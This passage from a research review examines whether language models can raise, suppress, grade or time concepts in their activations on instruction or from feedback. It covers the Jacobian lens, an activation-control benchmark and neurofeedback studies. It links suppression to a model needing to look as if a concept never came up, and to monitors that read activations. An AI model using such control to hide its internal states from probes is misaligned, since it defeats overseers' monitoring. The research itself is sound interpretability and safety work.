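Neither study measured the reading for the same word when the prompt didn't mention it. The directions of unrelated words are a rough substitute because they show the usual reading for an absent concept, but not what the reading for "aquariums" would be on this particular sentence if the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

### Concepts a model is ready to name

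Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, included this missing baseline. They also used a different reader, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer they compute a matrix J, which holds the derivatives of the final layer's activations with respect to that layer's activation, averaged over a thousand text passages. The lens then treats all the remaining layers as if they did nothing except multiply by J:

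word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the activation, norm rescales it as the model itself does before its output, and W is the output matrix. If J were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The J-space consists of sparse combinations of the directions that the lens reads. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but it had most of the effect in tests of what the model could report about its own states.

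Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" under instructions to concentrate on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in the lens at several layers was "orange". When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Neither number was in the prompt, so the model had done more than carry over words from its instructions.

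Across many trials, the target concept almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt gave no instruction. With "concentrate on", it appeared often, and more so in larger models. With "X is irrelevant to this task", it appeared much less often, but still more than with no instruction. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people think of a white bear more often after being told not to.

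The experiments also tested other wordings. For concepts and sums, the target appeared at the top of the lens almost as often when the prompt only mentioned it as when the prompt told the model to concentrate on it. With "Do not think about X", it appeared there about as often as with a bare mention. Only the wording that called the target irrelevant made it appear there much less often than a bare mention did.

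Much of the apparent effect of instruction could therefore come from naming the concept. The scoring may exaggerate the effect of naming, since a trial counted as positive if the target ranked first at any layer and any token, whether it appeared briefly after a mention or persisted after an instruction. Still, a study of self-modulation needs a condition that mentions the concept without asking the model to do anything with it.

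Whether a model counts as able to suppress a concept also depends on the baseline. When the prompt calls citrus fruits irrelevant, the model represents them less strongly than when the prompt merely mentions them, but more strongly than when the prompt doesn't mention them at all. Comparing with a mere mention tests whether the model can counteract the effect of naming a concept. Comparing with no mention is a harder test, and the relevant one for a model that needs to look as if the concept had never come up.

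Another experiment tested whether an instruction changes the model's representation of the text itself. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They ran similar tests with verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, using 24 examples of each. The instruction typically raised the lens score for the name of the imagined property by several standard deviations. The researchers also trained a probe on real examples of the property and removed the probe's J-space part. The instruction changed this probe's output by no more than about one standard deviation, whereas real examples changed it by three to six.

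So the instruction changed what the model was ready to say about the code but had little effect on how it represented the code. If this result generalizes, a model that copies a sentence about Norlandia while treating Norlandia as a real country might have the word "real" in its activations, but a probe for invented names would still give the same reading.

Gurnee and colleagues also found possible signs that a model registers its own failure to suppress a thought. They told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about each of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Words starting with "fail" reached the top five in the lens on 93% of trials, and "damn" on 82%. In the base model, before chat training, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when they told the model to think about the concept.

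The researchers tentatively interpret this as a trace of metacognition, meaning that the model represents something about its own thinking. They add that the instruction alone might bring up such words, whether or not suppression fails. They can hardly settle this with their data, because the concept reached the top five on nearly every trial, leaving almost no successful suppressions for comparison.

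### The six measures of the Activation Controllability Benchmark

Kowalski and colleagues turned the copying task into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open chat models from seven families, with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Each model copies 50 neutral sentences while the prompt names one of ten concepts, such as bread, denim or volcanoes. The researchers discard a trial if the copy is less than 85% similar to the original. They get each concept's direction in the same way as Lindsey but read it differently:

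reading = length of the activation × cosine

This is the ordinary projection from the first section. It changes when the activation turns towards the concept or changes in length.

The Engage measure compares "think about bread" with a baseline prompt that doesn't mention bread. For each sentence, the researchers average the reading over all tokens under each prompt, then use these averages to compute d′ across the 50 sentences. They average d′ over the ten concepts and take the layer with the highest value. The other measures are calculated similarly.

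| Measure | What the prompt asks | Formula | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | Think about bread | average d′(think) | Highest-scoring layer |
| Suppress | Do not think about bread | average of −d′(do not think) | Highest-scoring layer |
| Dial Rank | Think about bread at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4 | average ρ(level, reading) | Highest-scoring layer |
| Temporal Control | Think about bread only at the beginning, once in the middle, or only at the end | average of C(region) − C(think) | 90% of the way through |
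| Coverage | Think about bread | lowest average d′(think) among nine word classes | 90% of the way through |
| Layer Targeting | Think about bread only at layer n | average over layers of (R(n, n) − average R(any, n)) / σ(n) | All recorded layers |

In Dial Rank, ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the four readings rise in the requested order and −1 if they fall in that order. It doesn't depend on the size of the steps, so even tiny changes in the right order give a ρ of 1.

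In Temporal Control, C is the rise in the reading inside a third of the sentence minus the rise outside it, each divided by its own baseline spread. Suppose "only at the end" raises the reading by 3 standard deviations in the last third and by 1 elsewhere, so its C is 2. If plain "think about bread" raises it by 2.5 and 1.5, its C is 1, and the score for the last third is 2 − 1 = 1. Subtracting the plain instruction's C is necessary because a concept might grow stronger towards the end of a sentence without any instruction about timing.

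In Layer Targeting, R(n, n) is the rise at layer n when the prompt names layer n, R(any, n) is the rise at layer n when the prompt names any of the tested layers, and σ(n) is the baseline spread at layer n. A model that raises the concept equally at all layers scores zero.

To combine the measures, Kowalski and colleagues first put them on a common scale. For Dial Rank they use p = ½ + ½ρ, and for the others

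p = ½ + ½ × score / reference

where the reference is the score that counts as full control. A score of zero gives a p of 0.5. They then take the geometric mean G of the six values and report S = 2G − 1, which is 0 for no control and 1 for full control. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, has the highest S of all 25.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Reference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | 13.96 | 16.4 | 0.926 |
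| Suppress | 0.43 | 3.0 | 0.572 |
| Dial Rank | 1.00 | none | 1.000 |
| Temporal Control | 4.82 | 6.90 | 0.849 |
| Coverage | 3.42 | 4.11 | 0.916 |
| Layer Targeting | 0.027 | 5.0 | 0.503 |

The six values of p multiply to 0.207. The sixth root of 0.207 is 0.769, so S = 2 × 0.769 − 1 = 0.538.

This does not mean that Llama has about half of all possible control, because the score depends on the references used for scaling. For Engage, Temporal Control and Coverage, the reference is only 2% above the best score among these models. For Suppress and Layer Targeting, the researchers chose round numbers far above anything they observed, because scaling to the best score would have made very weak control look strong. A model with full marks on the other four measures and zero on these two would have an S of 0.587, so Llama is already close to the highest S possible with zero on both.

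The measures also overlap. Coverage is Engage computed within the weakest word class, and the two have a rank correlation of 0.81 across the 25 models. Kowalski and colleagues estimate that the six measures carry about as much information as four independent ones.

### Raising a concept and lowering it

Most of the models strongly increased their activation for a concept when asked. Engage was above 5 in 20 of the 25 models and reached 16.06 in GLM 4.6V, but the two GPT-OSS models scored only 0.74 and 0.83. The high scores are partly due to averaging each reading over a whole sentence, since neutral sentences differ little in how much they involve bread. The effect at a single token would be smaller relative to the noise. The benchmark also has no condition that mentions bread without an instruction, so it can't show how much of any increase comes from the mention alone.

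Suppress scores were close to zero in almost every model. Eighteen models scored between 0.10 and 0.56, and six scored slightly below zero. Only Gemma 4 31B, with a score of 1.45, pushed concepts well below the baseline, and it was also among the weakest at raising them. Models told not to think about bread generally represented it about as strongly as they did when the prompt never mentioned it.

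The choice of layer makes this result less certain. The researchers acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy values gives a positive score on average even if the instruction has no effect. This bias hardly matters for an Engage score of 14, but it could account for part of a Suppress score of 0.2.

A larger problem is that the layer with the best Suppress score may not be one where the concept is normally active. In an early layer, where no instruction has much effect, the score would be about zero whether or not the model can suppress anything. The paper also plots every layer of Gemma 3 27B, and the reading under "do not think" stayed near the baseline in all of them. But at a fixed depth of 90%, averaged over 20 models, some of the concept's activation remained under "do not think", mainly at punctuation and words like "the".

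These scores seem to contradict Lindsey's finding that concepts usually stay above the reference level under "don't think". Part of the difference comes from using the cosine instead of the projection, which is the cosine multiplied by the activation's length. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the cosine with the concept stayed above the baseline under "do not think", but the activations became shorter, so the projection was close to the baseline. As a hypothetical example, an activation with a length of 100 and a cosine of 0.10 has a projection of 10, as does one with a length of 80 and a cosine of 0.125.

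Kowalski and colleagues prefer the projection because it captures changes in both the length and the direction of the activation. But the cosine seems more informative about suppression. A shorter activation shrinks the projection for every concept, so it is not evidence that the model has suppressed bread in particular. Transformer layers also usually rescale the residual stream before using it, which removes most of the effect of length on later computation. Gemma failed to return the concept's cosine to its baseline. A monitor might use either measure, so a benchmark should report both.

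### Grading, timing and placement

Models were surprisingly good at varying intensity on request. Dial Rank was 0.90 or higher in 11 of the 25 models. It rounded to 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, so their readings followed the requested order for almost every sentence and concept. The lowest scores were 0.35 and 0.38, again from the GPT-OSS models. Verbal instructions were less reliable than numerical ones. "Think intensely about bread" raised the reading further in some models but lowered it in Mistral Small 3.1.

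Models controlled timing less precisely. The effect was stronger when they were asked for the concept only at the end of the sentence than when they were asked for it only at the beginning or in the middle. In a separate test, models were asked for the concept only during the first half of the sentence or only after the fourth word. The reading rose within the requested stretch, but the rise started and stopped too early in some models and too late in others.

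Asking the model to think about bread only on punctuation marks, or only on adjectives, had essentially no effect on where the concept appeared. Without such a request, the reading rises most at punctuation and at words like "the" and "a". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that the activations at these tokens have spare capacity, since copying a noun or a verb places more demands on the activation.

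No model could restrict a concept to one layer. Scores for Layer Targeting ranged from −0.035 to 0.054, against a reference of 5. The architecture makes the task hard, because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. It is also unclear how a model could learn which of its layers is the twentieth, since predicting ordinary text never requires this information.

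### Why newer models often score lower

S ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and did not consistently rise or fall with model size. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a forum post about the benchmark, reports that the newest model had the lowest S in five of the seven families. The benchmark's developers had expected the opposite. In the Gemma family, for example, S fell from 0.389 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.351 for Gemma 3 27B, then to 0.249 and 0.175 for the two Gemma 4 models.

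Results from other studies are mixed. Lindsey also saw a larger gap between "think" and "don't think" in older Claude models than in newer ones. The replication in open models found no clear trend with size, while Gurnee and colleagues found that the requested concept appeared in the lens more often in larger models. These comparisons use different measurements, so a trend in one need not appear in another.

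The benchmark's developers mention training for reasoning as a possible cause. They also suspect that control in newer models may have moved into forms that a single direction doesn't capture, such as the J-space. Nobody has yet checked this by running the benchmark's measures on the J-space.

Some of the decline might come from where the benchmark takes its readings. Lindsey found that in recent Claude models the concept fades before the last layer. If newer open models do the same, Coverage and Temporal Control would miss part of the effect, because the benchmark reads both at 90% of the model's depth. Qwen 3.6 27B partly fits this pattern, with an Engage of 3.27 at its best layer and a Coverage of −0.54 at 90% depth. The reading depth can't explain all of the decline, since Engage is low in the Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS models even at the best layer.

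The GPT-OSS models may be a special case because they write some reasoning before their final answer, and the benchmark uses only the final answer. They could have followed the instruction about bread while writing the reasoning, then copied the sentence without following it.

Every d′ also depends on how much a model's baseline readings vary from sentence to sentence, so a model with more variable readings gets a lower score for the same increase. A few unusually large coordinates could cause this variation. The replication found such coordinates in Gemma 3, where the readings were very noisy until the average activation was subtracted. A low S is therefore weak evidence that a newer model has less control, and scores are easier to compare between versions of one model than between model families.

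### When the effect appears in training

Olmo is a family of open models whose developers publish copies from many stages of training. Kowalski and colleagues ran the benchmark on copies of Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B from several stages. S was about 0.09 to 0.23 early in pretraining, when a model learns only to predict text, and about 0.38 by the end of pretraining. After the developers had trained the models to follow instructions, the final scores were 0.42 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger one. According to *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, both were slightly below an earlier peak.

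This training was not designed to teach control over activations. Most of the rise came before any chat training, which suggests that the effect comes from learning to predict text rather than learning to act as an assistant. If a document says a character is thinking about bread, bread is more likely to come up later, so a model that keeps the concept active would make better predictions.

The details of the curve are uncertain because the scores have no error bars and the researchers had to discard many trials at some stages for incorrect copying. One late version of the 7B model copied well enough in only 41% of trials, so its score comes from those trials alone.

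### Holding a concept during a harder task

Copying a sentence takes little computation, so a model might lose control of its activations during a harder task. Kowalski and colleagues tested this by having Gemma 3 27B take repeated derivatives of polynomials and factor the results, while also instructing it to think about one of 30 concepts. The 800 problems had five levels of difficulty. Without the instruction to think about a concept, accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest level to 11% on the hardest.

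Hard problems might shift the activations along many directions at once, so the researchers subtracted the average change in the other 29 concepts:

gap = change in the requested concept − average change in the other 29

The gap shrank by 0.026 d′ per level of difficulty. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.043 to a rise of 0.011, so the overall result is compatible with no decline. The researchers had set a precision target in advance and narrowly missed it. Accuracy on the problems was the same with and without the instruction.

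The results for individual concepts are more suggestive. The interval lay entirely below zero for 13 of the 30 concepts and entirely above it for two, whereas chance alone would put about one on each side. So difficulty probably weakens the effect for some concepts, partly because other concepts' readings rise as the problems get harder. The test covers only one model, and the estimated gap was positive even on the hardest problems.

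Gurnee and colleagues found a similar limit when Sonnet 4.5 had two hidden tasks at once. While copying a sentence, the model could hold two unrelated concepts almost as well as one. When it held a concept and also did a sum, the two rarely appeared at the same token. When one was in the lens's top ten words, the other was there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% when the researchers paired readings from separate prompts. The answer to the sum reached the top five in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only hidden task. Holding simple concepts seems to take little capacity, but calculations seem to need some of the same capacity.

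### Control or a record of the task?

A reader of *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* argued in the comments that the benchmark may not measure control, because a model has to represent any instruction in order to follow it. Given the prompt "think about bread at intensity 4", the activations might only record that bread is a side topic and that the requested strength is 4. Given "do not think about bread", the model might represent bread as something to avoid, along a different direction from the one for bread as a topic. The reading along the topic direction would then fall even though the model still represents bread.

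The benchmark's developers replied that such a representation is within the spirit of what they want to measure, because a model that responds differently to these instructions has changed its activations on request, whatever the mechanism. They compared this with visible reasoning, which some models can rephrase when a prompt tells them to. The reader had also suggested that the results fit a weaker mechanism, in which different prompts just produce different representations. The developers did not see a clear difference between this and a model changing its activations on request. They thought that requiring models to use the ability unprompted would test propensity rather than capability.

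The developers are right that the mechanism matters little to someone who depends on a reading, since the reading changes either way. But the objection limits what we can infer. A model that follows a stored note about bread needs no access to its own activations, and it might be unable to shift a direction that has no name. The objection also casts doubt on the Suppress results, because the model might represent bread as a thing to avoid along a direction that nobody measured. One could test this by training a probe on the copied tokens to distinguish "do not think about bread" from "do not think about denim". If the probe succeeds, the model has moved the information to another direction instead of removing it.

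### Attention tagging

Lindsey proposes a mechanism that involves no metacognition. An attention head is part of the attention layer that compares the current token with earlier ones and copies information from those that match. Some heads probably attend a little to almost everything in the prompt, so a little information about "aquariums" would reach every token of the copied sentence. An instruction to think about aquariums might tag some tokens as worth attending to, and an instruction not to think about them might do the reverse.

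The weight an attention head gives to an earlier token is proportional to e raised to a match score. If a tag raised the score by 2, the head would attend to that token about 7.4 (e²) times as much relative to the others. A request for higher intensity could raise the score further, so the reading would increase with the requested intensity without the model checking the result. Models already need a mechanism like this to write about a topic on request, and Lindsey suspects that they also use it when told to "think about" something.

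Several findings fit this account. Promised rewards and direct instructions had similar effects, as we would expect if the tag marks anything important. The effect appeared in a model with only 270 million parameters, where elaborate self-monitoring seems unlikely, and in Olmo before any chat training. The account would also explain why models can't target a layer, since heads at many depths could respond to the same tag.

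This account explains the calculation in the lens experiments less completely. A tag could make an attention head retrieve "3² − 2", but the model still had to compute nine and then seven while copying an unrelated sentence. That requires ordinary calculation as well as attention, but the model still doesn't need to know anything about its own activations. The words "fail" and "damn" are the best hint that more than attention and calculation is involved, but their cause is unclear.

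The evidence for tagging is indirect so far. Finding the effect in a small model is weak evidence of how a large one produces it, and none of these studies tested the explanation by changing the attention heads. Cheng and colleagues held attention patterns fixed in their steering experiments. A researcher could use the same method here by running the "think" prompt with the attention weights from the "don't think" prompt. If tagging is the main mechanism, most of the gap between the two readings should disappear.

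## Feedback experiments: reporting an internal score and learning to move it

In neurofeedback, a model has to work out how to move a score computed from its activations, without an instruction such as "think about bread" that specifies what to represent. Experiments of this kind have given conflicting results.

### Neurofeedback in people

*In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a typical neurofeedback experiment. A person in a brain scanner sees a circle on a screen and has to make it as large as possible. A classifier trained beforehand turns the person's brain activity into a score, which sets the circle's size, but nobody tells the person how this works. Over many trials, people can learn to produce the activity that the classifier rewards. If the classifier recognises the activity that goes with liking a face, for example, the researchers can then test whether the person now rates neutral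 faces as more attractive.

People have even learned to regulate single neurons in this way. Such training usually takes hours or days, during which the connections between neurons change. In the experiments below, the model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn only from the text in its prompt.

### Labels made from activations

Ji-An and colleagues tested seven chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used 1,200 short first-person descriptions of acceptable or unacceptable behaviour, half to choose directions in the activations and half for the experiments.

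At each layer studied, one direction came from a linear probe that separates moral from immoral behaviour. The others were principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512, numbered in order of how much the activations vary along them. The first components capture large differences between sentences, while component 512 captures very little variation and has no obvious meaning.

A sentence gets the label 1 if its average activation over all tokens has an above-median reading along the chosen direction, and 0 if the reading is below the median. Labels with eight levels gave similar results.

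The prompt shows the model up to 256 labelled sentences and describes the labels as scores of its "brain" activation. In the reporting task, the model reports whichever label, "0" or "1", has the higher logit. In the control tasks, the model has to imitate one of the labels, either by writing a sentence (explicit control) or while processing a random dataset sentence that the researchers insert as its reply (implicit control). The researchers measure control with Cohen's d, the difference between the mean readings for the two labels divided by their pooled standard deviation.

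A model might respond to the digits themselves, so the researchers also ran every test with the two labels swapped.

### Reporting and control along the same directions

Reporting and control both improved with more examples. Both were generally best with the morality probe, followed by early principal components and then late ones. Reports on the morality probe improved quickly and then levelled off. Reports were well above chance for many components, but control along the late ones was weak. Implicit control was much weaker than explicit control.

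This is the most direct comparison so far between reporting and control, because the same model does both along the same directions. Accuracy and d have no common unit, so each needs a reference score. For reporting, Ji-An and colleagues provide the accuracy of a classifier with full access to the activations, and the models fell far short of it.

We can also estimate a reference score for explicit control. If readings are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the sentences above the median average 0.798σ above the centre, with a spread of 0.603σ. The sentences below the median mirror this. A model that wrote typical sentences of either label on request would therefore reach

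d = (2 × 0.798) / 0.603 = 2.65

Researchers could then express each ability as a share of its reference score. Without that step, the results show that both abilities are stronger for the same directions, but not how much the abilities differ.

Some of the gap probably comes from the order of computation. The model produces its report at the end of the network, so the report can draw on every layer, but only computation up to a given layer can shift the reading there. When the sentence was fixed, control was close to zero in the early layers. In later layers it grew with depth and was stronger in larger models. The shift along the probe's direction built up until the layer where the researchers had trained the probe, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last layer. Lindsey saw a similar late decline in recent Claude models.

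When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it sometimes pushed the probe's reading beyond the range of ordinary sentences.

### The "metacognitive space"

Ji-An and colleagues use "metacognitively reportable space" for the directions a model can report, and "metacognitively controllable space" for those it can control. They argue that both have far fewer dimensions than the activations.

To estimate the size of the controllable space, they divide the effect on the target direction by the average effect on all the principal components they tested. This ratio, the control precision, was above 1 on average for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. They conclude that the space has between 32 and 128 dimensions.

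That estimate is rough, since they tested only seven components and chose the threshold of 1 themselves. More seriously, prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did. The models may simply have written more obviously moral or immoral sentences, which would move many early components at once. A large shift along a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model found that direction.

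Ji-An and colleagues don't claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

### Reporting the strength of a belief

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, applied the reporting task to a less obvious property. They asked models questions with two competing answers. For example, they might tell a model that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France is New York, and then ask it for the capital of France. They call the model's representation of a possible answer, here Paris or New York, a "belief".

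To measure a belief, they copy one activation from the model's reasoning into a separate run, where it replaces the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentions Paris, they count Paris as present in that activation. The dominance of a belief is the share of layers and tokens at which it is present, leaving out tokens where neither answer appears.

The researchers sorted the dominance scores into low, medium and high. They showed each model 30 labelled questions, ten of each kind, and asked it to label more than 800 others.

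| Model | Accuracy on factual questions | Accuracy on questions about pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 to 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.35 |

Guessing at random among three labels gives an accuracy of 0.33, and all results except Llama's on pronouns were significantly better than that. But 0.33 may be too low a baseline if some labels are correct more often than others. In one test, Gemma labelled the false answer's dominance low for 54% of questions, medium for 29% and high for 17%. If the true shares were 60%, 25% and 15%, a model that assigned labels at random in Gemma's proportions would have an accuracy of 0.42.

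A reader could also predict some of the labels from the wording of the questions alone, because the false answer was more dominant when the prompt attributed it to an encyclopedia rather than an anonymous Reddit post.

The researchers therefore ran a further test in which they left the text unchanged and added an activation that represents the false answer while the model read the question. Gemma then labelled the false answer's dominance as high for 47% of factual questions, up from 17%, and Llama did so for 24%, up from 7%. On the pronoun questions, the effect was less consistent for Gemma and absent for Llama.

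This is better evidence than the accuracies, because a change in the text cannot explain the shift. But it does not show that the models monitor their beliefs. A model's activations represent whatever text it reads, so adding a representation of New York may work much like mentioning New York more forcefully. Adding unrelated activations of the same strength would at least show whether the shift depends on what the added activations represent.

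Timing is also a problem, because the dominance scores came from earlier runs in which the model reasoned before answering. In the reporting task, the model only read the question, so it was predicting what had happened in another run rather than reporting its current state.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested control only by intervening on models from outside. When they strengthened the answer that a model had not chosen, the difference between the two answers' logits moved in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is a lenient standard, since the model didn't have to change its answer.

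### The objection that examples are enough

Labelled examples can give the answer away in Ji-An and colleagues' control tasks too. If the examples labelled 1 are about helping people, a model told to imitate that label can write about helping people, and a sentence on that subject would raise the reading on the morality probe no matter who wrote it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* calls this the trivial mechanism and distinguishes it from a metacognitive mechanism, which uses information about the activations.

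The paper proposes a stricter test based on privileged access, the special access that people have to their own minds. You know that you are hungry without having to watch yourself eat, for instance. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if two conditions hold:

- An observer who sees only the model's input and output cannot reliably work out the quantity.
- The model can access it, because its internal states encode it.

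Explicit control with a morality probe clearly fails the first condition. The paper argues that implicit control fails it too, even though the researchers choose the sentence. After reading the examples, the model may plan a moral sentence of its own, and traces of that plan may remain in the activations when it processes the researchers' sentence instead.

The second argument is a good reason not to call the result metacognition, but it doesn't invalidate the result, because a plan the model never writes out still changes its activations.

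### A fixed sentence and a running score

*In-Context Neurofeedback* removes the labelled examples. The prompt tells the model to repeat one sentence at every turn and to make its score as high as possible, but doesn't explain the score. After each turn, the model sees its score from 0 to 100, which is the probability that a probe assigns to a property such as positive sentiment. A session has 50 turns, so the model could try something and adjust based on the score.

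In a second version of each session, the score is 100 minus this number, which rewards the opposite state. In a third, the scores are random. A model that can control its internal state should end with a higher reading when high readings earn high scores than when low readings do. The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models at five depths, with probes for sentiment, morality and truth. After each turn, they also asked the model to judge the sentence, for example as positive or negative.

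On sentiment, readings at the middle layer rose in all three versions, even with random scores. After correction for the number of tests, the two opposite rewards produced a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons. More than half of these 45 came from sentiment, and 19 came from one model, Qwen3 8B. All the effects were below d = 0.5. Even at d = 0.5, someone who saw a single reading could guess correctly which reward the model had received only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

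Telling the models that a probe on their activations produced the score did not help. The number of significant comparisons fell to 38.

The paper concludes that these models show no reliable control over privileged states. Still, 45 significant results in 120 comparisons is far more than chance would produce, so the feedback evidently had some effect. The paper's full results suggest that much of this effect was not control. Sixty of the comparisons concern the probe's reading, and the rest concern the model's own judgements. The reading moved significantly with the reward in 24 of the 60, but in at least 11 others it moved clearly against the reward (one-sided p ≥ 0.995). Chance alone would produce fewer than one such reversal.

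Sentiment may also be a poor choice of target, because a run of high scores is itself good news. Since the readings tended to rise anyway, scores would rise for a model rewarded for positive readings and fall for one rewarded for negative readings. If encouraging scores make the activations more positive and discouraging ones make them less so, the two models' readings will diverge even if neither model can control them. This could be one reason so many of the significant results came from sentiment.

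### Having a second model write the sentences

The fixed-sentence test doesn't show that pattern-matching produced the earlier results, only that it could have. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* tests this more directly. It distinguishes three ways in which a model's score could move as instructed:

- The scores reveal which sentences work, and the model writes more of them. This needs no access to the activations.
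- The model chooses its sentences with the help of access to its own activations.
- The model changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

In the first experiment, a writer model produces a sentence of 10 to 20 words, a subject model processes it, and the writer receives a score computed from the subject's activations. The writer and subject can be the same model or different models. A writer cannot have privileged access to a different model, so if such access helps, a model should be able to move its own score more than another equally skilled model can.

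The researchers used 42 scoring rules, called readouts, and designed most of them to be hard to guess. Only six are probes for sentiment, morality or truth. Others use random directions among the later principal components or directions that the words of a sentence do not predict well. Twelve measure the path of the activations, such as how sharply it turns from one token to the next. In one session, Qwen3.5 27B had to raise a score, starting from a sentence about subcontractors that scored 61. It then wrote about an ancient library, which scored 78, and a mysterious artifact, which scored 21.

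A typical sentence scores 50, and the lowest and highest 1% of sentences are 100 points apart. Because scores drift as a conversation gets longer, each session with real scores has a control session with random ones. The analysis uses the quantities below, shown with invented numbers.

| Quantity | Formula in words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control effect | Average reading with real scores − average reading with random scores | Told to raise the score: 60 − 57 = 3. Told to lower it: 55 − 57 = −2 |
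| Objective difference | Control effect when told to raise the score − control effect when told to lower it | 3 − (−2) = 5 |
| Predicted effect | Average over pairs of different models + writer's competence + subject's susceptibility | 6 + 8 + 2 = 16 |
| Diagonal excess | A model's effect on itself − its predicted effect | 17 − 16 = 1 |

The objective difference removes any effect of real scores that doesn't depend on the instruction. If real scores raised the reading by 3 points under both instructions, the difference would be zero.

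The diagonal excess tests for privileged access by measuring how much further a model moves its own score than predicted. The prediction ​combines the model's competence, which is how well it moves other models' scores as a writer, and its susceptibility, which is how easily other writers move its scores as a subject. The researchers estimate both from the 20 pairs in which writer and subject differ. They count movement in the instructed direction as positive and set negative predictions to zero. The name refers to the diagonal of the grid of writers and subjects, where both are the same model.

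By turn 20, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own readouts by an average of 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11. If scores are normally distributed, 24 points is about 1.1 standard deviations. The other three models' average changes were within a point of zero. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' readouts by similar amounts, and the diagonal excess was not significantly above zero for any model. So the experiment found no evidence that access to its own activations helps a model choose sentences that move its readouts.

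It also suggests that changes in processing contribute little. When Mistral Small 3.2 or OLMo 3.1 wrote the sentences, Gemma and Qwen received the same instructions and scores as before and could have shifted their own readings while processing the other model's sentences, but their readings did not change.

The prediction assumes that competence and susceptibility add. If some subjects respond twice as strongly to every writer, the two would multiply instead, and the prediction could be too high or too low. The result also depends mainly on two models, because the other three had no effect on themselves. A small benefit of privileged access could therefore have gone unnoticed, but it is unlikely to explain most of a 24-point effect when outsiders did about as well.

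Gemma's result also casts doubt on the estimated size of the controllable space. The 24 points are an average over 42 readouts. If Gemma had moved only the six with a clear meaning, it would have had to move them by an average of 168 points (24 × 42 / 6), which is more than the whole range of scores for ordinary sentences. So Gemma must also have moved some of the less clear ones. A model may look far more limited with one attempt and binary labels, as in Ji-An and colleagues' tasks, than after 20 turns of numerical feedback.

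### The same sentence at every turn

In the second experiment, the researchers insert the same sentence as the model's reply in each of 30 turns. The model writes nothing, so sessions with the same sentence and instructions differ only in the scores they display. Because the model can't choose better sentences, it can follow the instruction only by changing its processing. The experiment covers 40 sentences and ten models, including the five from the first experiment.

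| Model | Movement of its own readouts when it writes (points) | Objective difference with a fixed sentence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 11 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Not tested | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, OLMo 3.1 32B | Within 1 of zero | Within 0.2 of zero |
| Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 32B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B | Not tested | Within 0.2 of zero |

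The first column gives the score's movement in the instructed direction, while the second gives the difference between the scores under the two instructions. Qwen3.5's 1.8 points therefore amount to an average of 0.9 points in each direction, less than a tenth of the movement it achieved by writing.

In the two successful Qwen models, the effect appeared within a few turns, lasted to the end, and was the same whether or not the prompt explained the readout. Most of it came from readouts two thirds of the way through the network, and almost none from readouts one third of the way through. This fits Ji-An and colleagues' finding that control grows with depth. Gemma's effect is less convincing because it appeared only in the last turns and, at turn 30, only when the prompt explained the readout.

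The effects in the two Qwen models are hard to explain as side effects of the scores. Good news might make a model's activations more positive, but most of the readouts have nothing to do with sentiment, so this effect should largely cancel out in the average. The researchers acknowledge that the effects could still arise if random scores affect a model differently depending on whether it is prompted to raise or lower the score. They calculated the uncertainty by resampling the sentences but not the readouts, so we can be more confident that the effects would recur with new sentences than with new readouts.

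They are also very small. If scores are normally distributed, 1.8 points is 0.08 standard deviations. Someone who saw a single score, without knowing which sentence it came from, could correctly guess whether the model was trying to raise or lower it about 52% of the time.

Gemma moved its scores furthest by writing but showed the smallest effect of the three models when the sentence was fixed, so skill at finding good sentences does not seem to go with control over processing. Control in response to feedback also does not seem to go with control in response to instructions. Qwen3.6 27B was among the weaker models at raising a named concept in Kowalski and colleagues' benchmark, while Llama 3.1 8B, which ranked first in that benchmark, showed only small and inconsistent effects in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. However, the studies use different measures, and no study has run both tests on the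 same directions.

### How much of the first claim survives

Ji-An and colleagues claimed that models can both report and control their activations. The claim about control holds in a weak sense, because examples and scores in a prompt can lead a model to write sentences that shift its readings substantially. But outsiders can produce similar shifts, so the shifts are not evidence that the model has access to its internal states.

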